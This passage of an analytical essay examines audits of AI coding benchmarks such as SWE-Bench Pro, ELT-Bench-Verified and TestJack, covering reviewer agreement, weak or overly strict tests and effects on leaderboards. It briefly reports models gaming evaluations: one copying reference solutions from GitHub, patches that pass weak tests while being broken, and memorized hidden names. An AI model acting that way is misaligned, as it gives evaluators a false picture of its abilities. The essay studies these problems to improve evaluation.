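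OpenAI does not report how often the two routes agreed on whether a task was broken at all, but the totals set limits on it. Of the 286 tasks, the agent route flagged 200 as broken and the engineers flagged 249. If the engineers flagged all 200 of the agent route's tasks, the two routes agreed on 237 tasks, or 83%. If the overlap was as small as possible, they agreed on 163, or 57%. Two reviewers flagging the same numbers of tasks at random would agree on about 65%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore at most 0.51 and could have been much lower.

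The engineers and the agent pipeline differed most on low-coverage tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the pipeline assigned it to 4.1%, or about 30. That 39-task gap is most of the 49-task difference between the two totals. However, the agents may have judged some of those 39 tasks broken but put them in another category, so the label may account for fewer than 39 tasks of the difference.

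OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative, catching the same broad problems as the engineers but undercounting those that overlapped. Failed attempts probably helped the agents find strict tests more than weak ones, which let incomplete patches pass. To find a weak test, a reviewer has to compare each requirement with the tests or think of a wrong solution that would pass.

The engineers may also have been too demanding. SWE-Bench Pro's long requirement lists contain details that no test checks, and an engineer can easily report each one as missing coverage even when it hardly matters. *Veritas* avoids much of this uncertainty by running an incomplete patch against the tests. Doing the same for the 69 disputed tasks would have shown how many tests let an incomplete patch pass, and engineers would then only have had to judge whether the missing piece was important.

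### The 37 tasks left out of the engineers' count

OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the total of 249, since the engineers apparently did not count the other 37 of the 286 tasks as broken.

If three of the five engineers had labeled a task "not broken", that would have been its most common label, because no single defect could get more than two votes, even if the other two engineers each chose several. So if all five gave a label, at least three must have reported some defect on each of the 286 tasks. A simple majority vote would have found all 286 broken, or 39% of the benchmark.

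OpenAI must have used some further criterion, but its description of the method omits the rule for combining five labels into one verdict. The severity ratings are the most likely explanation. If three engineers found only minor faults, OpenAI could reasonably have left the task out of the total. The further reviews may also have overturned some majorities, or OpenAI may have required several engineers to agree on the same defect. For example, if two engineers vote "not broken", two report a strict test and one reports an underspecified prompt, three of the five report a defect but no single defect has a majority.

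The choice changes the headline estimate by up to five percentage points and affects how accurate the filter appears. If most engineers really found a defect in every flagged task, none of the filter's 286 flags was a false alarm, even though the agents and the researcher dismissed 86 of them. The absence of false alarms makes it more likely that the engineers expected to find faults and set a low bar for reporting them.

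### Whether 30% is the right estimate

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the 27.4% from the agent route and the 34.1% from the engineers. Each percentage is the number of broken tasks found among the 286, divided by all 731. The engineers never reviewed the other 445 tasks, so neither percentage includes any defects that the filter missed.

| Basis for the count | Broken tasks | Share of 731 |
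| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% |
| Engineers, if 5% of the unreviewed tasks are also broken | about 271 | 37% |
| Engineers, if 10% of them are | about 294 | 40% |
| Every flagged task | 286 | 39.1% |

Scale's repair project suggests that OpenAI's filter may have missed a substantial number of defective tasks. Scale's last round of audits left 531 tasks unflagged, but a final review added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 tasks. According to the totals in Dan and colleagues' paper, at least 77 of those 94 came from the unflagged group, which is about one in seven of the unflagged tasks. If OpenAI's filter missed defects at that rate, the engineers' total would rise to about 43%.

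That figure is probably too high, because Scale's standard, unlike OpenAI's, also covered details that a solver could reasonably infer. Most of Scale's additions were short, such as an exact value or the order of some items.

Filters also vary a great deal in how many tasks they flag, so a count of flags is of little use until somebody has checked them. An earlier automated audit at Scale flagged 387 of the same 731 tasks, or 53%, compared with OpenAI's 39% and the 27% in Scale's last round. That last figure is lower partly because engineers had already revised many of the tasks.

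Scale's list of repairs provides a separate estimate of the number of defects. It contains 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 15 with instructions that contradicted the tests and 34 with insufficient tests. These 190 tasks make up 26% of the benchmark, close to the agent route's 27.4%. The two teams may have found different tasks, and some of Scale's repairs were minor. But Scale had no reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark, so the similar total supports OpenAI's estimate.

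As on SWE-bench Verified, the best score, 80.3% (587 tasks), is higher than the defects would seem to allow. If all 249 tasks on the engineers' list were impossible, a model could pass at most 482. Low-coverage tests don't prevent a model from passing, so counting the 69 tasks with that as their main fault as passable raises the limit to 551. The best model must still have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder or impossible.

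The model may have guessed or remembered the missing details, or found them online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked GitHub. The engineers may also have called some tasks broken that had only small flaws. The estimate is therefore best read as the share of tasks whose grades need checking, and it is more likely too low than too high because no engineer reviewed the other 445 tasks.

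### The withdrawal and Scale's response

OpenAI retracted its recommendation and advised developers to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully. It did not name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically to test models.

Scale responded most fully in October 2026, when Dan and colleagues, nearly all of them at Scale, published SWE-Bench Pro V2. They cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, and they repaired or removed a larger share of the tasks, 480 of 731 (66%). For 223 of the 480, however, they changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite when only a few tests mattered.

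Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. The most serious flags got a second independent review and then a check by the project team. The engineers could correct a task's instructions but did not change its tests to match, so Scale discarded most tasks with faulty tests. In all, it removed 89 tasks and kept 642.

Scale then had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, write a solution from the repaired instructions. Scale accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is much stronger evidence that the instructions are fair than another opinion would be.

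The models' results also suggest that many of the original failures were unfair. One group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions includes 18 that every model Scale tested on the old version had failed. All the leading models now solve 15 of those 18. The best model solves 99.4% of the new version.

The engineers' solutions show that the tests accept at least one independent, correct patch, but not that the tests reject incomplete ones. In its audits, Scale looked for weak tests by reading them and confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but that doesn't establish whether a partial fix would fail too. Removing pieces of each gold patch, as *Veritas* did for DeepSWE, would be a stricter check of the 642 remaining tasks.

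## Late 2026: automated audits and benchmarks written by engineers

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about two hours for each flagged task. Few benchmark builders can pay for that work again whenever testing a new model reveals new faults, but an AI auditor can repeat it for a small fraction of the price. The auditor's verdicts are useful only if they match those of careful human reviewers, which is hard to measure when the reviewers disagree.

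### SPICE and an unreliable answer key

Bhatia and colleagues built their SPICE tool in 2025, after labelling 840 items by hand. It applies OpenAI's 2024 rubric using two prompts. To rate issue clarity, a model reads only the issue's title and text. The prompt contains a checklist of common complaints, such as missing context, which the team compiled from the reasons OpenAI's engineers had written for 20 issues. To rate the tests, the model works through Aider, a coding assistant that supplies the gold patch, the test files and a condensed map of the rest of the project. If the model finds fault with the tests, it must also give a counterexample, such as a valid patch that the tests would reject. SPICE runs each prompt three times and takes the majority label.

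The team tried several models on 110 items from OpenAI's campaign, using the three engineers' majority label as the answer key. The best model for each question matched the key on 87.3% of items for issue clarity and 68.5% for tests.

SPICE did little better than a program that passes every item without reading it. By the earlier estimate, a majority of OpenAI's engineers faulted the issue text in 12% to 14% of all items, so such a program would be right on issue clarity about 87% of the time, as often as SPICE. A majority faulted the tests in about 38% of items, so the program would score about 62% on tests, some six points below SPICE. These baselines are approximate because the 110 items had a different mix of projects from the full set. GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model in the comparison, did best on issue clarity, perhaps only because it flagged problems less often than stronger models.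 On tests it scored 41.8%, worse than random guessing.

The key also contains mistakes. In the simple model fitted earlier to the engineers' labels for tests, a majority of three engineers is right on about 90% of items. A perfect auditor would then score only about 90%, and an auditor that missed the same faults as the engineers could score higher. The team had built SPICE's clarity prompt from the reasons the engineers gave, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

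Bhatia and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the tool's answers directly. Four members of their annotation team read SPICE's labels and explanations for 48 items. Two people reviewed each item, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 93.5% of the clarity labels but only 60% of the test labels. Seeing the tool's answer first should have made them more likely to agree with it, so the low figure for tests is more convincing than the high one for clarity. SPICE tended to be too strict and sometimes rejected simple but valid tests.

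SPICE costs about $5.10 per 1,000 items, compared with the team's estimate of $100,000 for engineers, but the team recommends human review of the test labels. Having one engineer spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 items at $75 an hour would cost about $25,000. A builder could reduce that by sending people only the items on which SPICE's three runs disagree. The runs agreed slightly less than chance would predict on test labels that the evaluators rejected (an alpha of −0.059), compared with an alpha of 0.45 on those they accepted. This method would still miss any fault that all three runs overlook.

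### ELT-Bench-Verified: what the answer key assumed

Later auditors could run code as well as read it. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, March 2026) audited ELT-Bench, a set of 100 data-engineering tasks. In each task, an agent copies data from several sources into a warehouse, then writes database queries in SQL to turn the raw data into finished tables. The grader passes a table only if every column matches its reference column.

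An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks but got only 46 of the 203 tables right. In 81 tasks, its tables had at least one mismatched column, with 660 mismatched columns in total.

The researchers gave a second agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, the task descriptions, source data, reference columns and failed attempts. For each mismatched column, this auditor wrote and ran alternative queries to find one that reproduced the reference values exactly. It found one for 630 of the 660 columns. Each of these queries shows a calculation that produces the reference values, so someone can judge whether the task description called for it. For the other 30 columns, none of the readings of the description that the auditor tried produced the reference values, which suggests that the values were wrong.

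A data engineer then read the auditor's reports on all 660 columns and sorted each column into one of 14 categories, according to what had gone wrong and whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The benchmark was at fault in 33% of the columns. These were spread across 67 of the 81 failed tasks, so 82.7% of the failed tasks contained a benchmark error. Many of those tasks also contained the agent's own mistakes, so the benchmark did not necessarily cause all 67 failures.

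Three other annotators classified a random sample of 50 columns. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more reviewers, was 0.85 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They disagreed on 4 of the 50 columns. Kappa was 0.755 for the exact category.

This is far better than the 0.41 for OpenAI's engineers on tests, but the annotators had an easier job because they worked from a finished report that contained a diagnosis and evidence. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the reports were right, since three people who read the same mistaken diagnosis may all accept it. The data engineer found no report whose main diagnosis needed correction, which could mean that the auditor was excellent or that its explanations were persuasive. Zanoli and colleagues could have tested this by including some reports with deliberate errors and counting how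 many the engineer caught.

To correct the benchmark, the researchers changed the grader to accept equivalent answers, such as numbers that differ only by rounding or the same rows in another order. They also removed the 30 columns with unreliable reference values. The same agent's score then rose from 46 tables (22.66%) to 66 (32.51%).

Both corrections could only raise the score, because they made the grader accept more or check less. The researchers also based the grader's changes on one agent's mismatches, so an agent that formats its answers differently may gain less. They left ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they thought agents should be able to handle uncertainty. But a grader that compares values with a single reference accepts only one reading, so part of the corrected score still depends on guessing which reading the builders intended.

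### TestJack: new tests for solutions that passed

*TestJack*, published in October 2026, describes a tool that looks for wrong solutions that a benchmark accepted, which an audit of failures cannot find. For each accepted attempt, an AI agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the model's patch, one with the gold patch and one with neither. It breaks the instructions into separate requirements, looks for any that the hidden tests do not check, and writes a new test for each fault it suspects. The new test must pass with the gold patch and fail with the model's. A second agent then rejects the test if it checks for anything the instructions do not require, and it decides what they require without using the gold patch.

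The two checks guard against different mistakes. An AI-written test may expect the wrong result, and running it on the gold patch usually exposes that. But the gold patch also contains arbitrary choices that other solutions need not share, so a test can pass on it and still be unfair to them. An earlier tool, PatchDiff, looked for differences in behaviour between models' patches and gold patches. According to the *TestJack* paper, reviewers could confirm that the model's patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing cases they examined.

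In one DeepSWE task, the official test checked that one compressed snapshot was shorter than another. A model's patch passed by cutting off the end of the data whenever it was too long, which left a file that no program could decompress. Another DeepSWE task was to let programmers assign new values to selected positions in a list. One patch overwrote the list while still reading values from it, so assigning a list's own items back to it in reverse order gave the wrong result. The official tests missed this error because they only assigned values from a separate list.

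Across five benchmarks, the tool rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted attempts by leading models, or 34.4%. This lowered the models' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Three of the five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, were designed to avoid weak tests.

Anyone can rerun these tests to see what a patch does without relying on the agent's account. But the AI agent also judges whether the instructions required the tested behaviour, and engineers often disagree about such questions. Independent engineers could read a random sample of the rejected patches to estimate how often the agent is too demanding.

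The method also depends on the gold patch being right. In the SWE-Bench Pro flipt task where the original contributor accidentally reversed the operator "is not one of", a correct new test would fail on the gold patch, and the tool would discard the test. The tool examines only attempts that passed, so it doesn't look for overly strict tests. Its corrections can only lower scores, whereas those in ELT-Bench-Verified could only raise them, so a builder who wants the true score has to audit both passes and failures.

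Because auditing every attempt is expensive, the researchers also tried auditing a random sample of attempts and rerunning each new test on all the other attempts at the same task, which often contain the same mistake. On three of the benchmarks, this method found 72.4% of the faults for 15.4% of the cost.

### Errors in reference solutions

Reference answers can be wrong even when experts write them for a benchmark, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found. As models improve, a mismatch with the reference becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose experts make mistakes in 5 of 100 reference solutions, and a model gets 2 other questions wrong. An auditor that treats the reference as correct would mark the model wrong on all 7 mismatches, although the experts are wrong on 5 of them. But rechecking only the mismatches can raise a score and never lower it, so a fair recheck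 would also include some of the answers that matched.

### Unstated names, scores and rankings

Some defects are regular enough for a program to find without judging whole solutions. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that examines test code in five programming languages without running it. It lists every name, file path and fixed piece of text that a test depends on, and classifies each one to show auditors which ones the task description does not state and a solver could not infer. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the dependencies it flagged were real problems (precision), and it found 92.9% of the problems that existed (recall).

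Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark whose coding tasks, called milestones, depend on one another in chains. Of the 98 graded milestones, 25 contained a test that relied on an unstated name or path that nobody could reasonably infer. Ding then compared build units, the parts of a project that compile together, across 35 published runs. Units with tests that relied on such a name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without them.

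The affected units may also have been harder in ways the comparison did not capture, so a further experiment gives better evidence of cause. Ding took the reference solutions, which pass the tests, and withheld one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled, so one missing name is usually enough to make a working solution fail.

Yet the leaderboard's ranking held up when Ding removed the affected tests. A defect can lower every agent's score without changing their order. The order changes only if the defect affects the agents unequally, and by more than the gap between them. Suppose a benchmark has 80 fair tasks and 20 that depend on a hidden name. Agent A solves 90% of the fair tasks and agent B solves 85%. If both fail all the unfair tasks, A scores 72 and B scores 68, so A still ranks first. If B solves 6 of the unfair tasks because it memorized their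 hidden names, it scores 74 and overtakes A.

Ding found some of this unequal effect. The defective tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, and they shifted scores within individual projects, but not enough to change the overall ranking. These shifts could still mislead someone choosing an agent for one kind of project. Similarly, the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised scores but changed the order of the models little.

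In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that weak tests had a bigger effect on rankings. They strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

The top agent lost about 21% of its accepted patches, not much more than the others. At the average rate of loss, its score would have been 63.2%, only one point higher. It fell four places mainly because the leading agents' scores were so close that small differences in the share of patches lost could reorder them. The size of a lead therefore matters as much as the number of defects, and a 15-point lead will probably survive an audit that could erase a one-point lead.

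Changes that raise every score can also leave the differences between scores nearly unchanged. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared how well coding agents extend code written by agents and code written by people. In one version, the agents could see tests from earlier requests, which revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. For the two models with usable data, scores rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on both kinds of code. The gap between scores on the two kinds changed by no more than 1.5 points, which could have been chance.

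Whether a defect matters therefore depends on how people use the result. A buyer choosing between two agents needs them to be ranked correctly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds, so a score that is 15 points too low could be a serious error there even if every model is ranked correctly.

### Automating most of the review

One proposal is to have AI agents check every item and people review only the disputed ones. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, already works partly this way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes two checks that maintainers can run whenever a user proposes a change to a task. One sends the instructions and the logs of earlier attempts to an AI auditor. The other rebuilds the task's environment and confirms that the reference solution still passes. The auditor can draft a fix, which goes into a separate file for a maintainer to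 review.

Automated audits make it practical to keep correcting a benchmark after release, instead of waiting for one large audit years later. Maintainers still have to decide how much a solver should infer, and they may approve a fix that reads well but is wrong, because checking it properly takes much longer than reading it.

People also need to check items the automated auditor approved. For *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of software bugs, an AI model checked whether the hidden tests were too specific. Four human reviewers then examined 50 bugs from the final set. At least three of the four accepted the tests for every bug, and all four did for 47. This is good evidence that the accepted tests are mostly fair, although with only 50 bugs, the 95% interval includes error rates up to about 7%. The sample came only from the final set, so it can't show how many bugs the model wrongly rejected.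 Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's filter had flagged, engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the investigator agents did, so the agents may have cleared some faulty ones.

An auditing program can also be broken without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists seven such faults in a pipeline that tested the validity of question benchmarks. One function was supposed to change the answer labels to see how scores responded, but on two benchmarks it had no effect in the main scoring code, and the pipeline still produced plausible numbers. The researchers introduced another of the seven faults while repairing this one. A builder can guard against such faults by planting known defects and checking that the auditor finds them.

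### Tasks written for the test

OpenAI's preferred remedy is to have experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models. Ding's results give this some support. In four other benchmarks, at least a third of the tasks had unstated dependencies when the instructions came from release notes or AI-written summaries. Almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests.

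Writers must still decide what to disclose. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) explains the difficulty for tasks that add new features, whose names do not yet exist in the project. If the instructions omit a name that the tests use, the solver has to guess it, but listing every new function in the reference solution gives away part of the design. The paper's DefUse method discloses only the names through which the tests and the solution interact. It would supply the name of pylint's `get_annotation` function without revealing how the function works, but a builder would still have to check separately for unstated behaviour, such as the extra SymPy requirements.

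Benchmarks can also avoid testing internal names. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the instructions specify the external interface that the grader uses and which outputs must match the reference. Many steps also provide public checks that the agent can run, while the final grading usually uses different, hidden cases. The interface has to be especially clear in long tasks, because each step adds another chance of a mismatch between the instructions and the grading. If that chance is 5% per step, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of including at least one unfair step.

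Tasks written specifically for a benchmark may still have weak tests. DeepSWE's prompts were written from scratch, yet auditors found that some were underspecified and that some tests accepted incomplete solutions. A writer who knows the intended solution can easily forget that the reader doesn't know it. The best safeguard is probably to have a second engineer solve the task from the instructions alone, as Scale did for its repairs. This adds to the cost, and the builder also has to pay for new tasks once models have learned the old ones.

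### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge

Tests can also miss much of what makes a change acceptable. Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) in October. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them.

*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) contains 303 tasks from 75 Python projects, with constraints based on comments that reviewers made on real pull requests. Separate tests check whether a patch works and whether it meets the constraints. Of the 644 patches that worked, 221 (34%) broke at least one constraint, even though the agents had been told what the constraints were.

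Someone has to decide what a maintainer would accept, and maintainers have their own preferences. Rejecting a patch over a preference the instructions don't mention repeats the old problem of unstated requirements, but if the instructions spell out every preference, the benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can follow a checklist. Having maintainers read each patch would be slow, and an AI judge that predicts their decisions would need to be checked regularly against their actual decisions.

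Two maintainers of the same project may also disagree about whether to merge a patch. If they agree on only 80% of patches, a model cannot satisfy both every time, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing how good human contributors would score. A benchmark builder could measure this by mixing patches from such contributors with the models' patches and having two maintainers grade each patch without knowing who wrote it.

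### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes that organisations publish audit results alongside their scores, with a second score on any cleaner subset and an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either of its 2026 audits.

The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on its Expert-SWE (Internal) benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for competitors and did not say how it had built or checked the tasks. A reader cannot tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better coding or a few faulty items.

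An audit trail does not reduce the need for engineers, because somebody still has to do the audit. A company could meet the rule with a superficial review or a long document that few buyers read. A superficial review would be easier to detect if the company published a label for each item, with the evidence behind it, than if it only stated that experts had checked the benchmark.

If the evidence is published with a list of hidden requirements, future models could memorize the exact names and messages the tests expect and pass unfair items that way. This matters little for items that the builder removes or repairs in the next version. For a private benchmark still in use, the company could give all the evidence to an independent auditor and publish only the number of defects, the rules for counting them and the corrected score. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor, who would need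 to have access to the tasks and no stake in the result.
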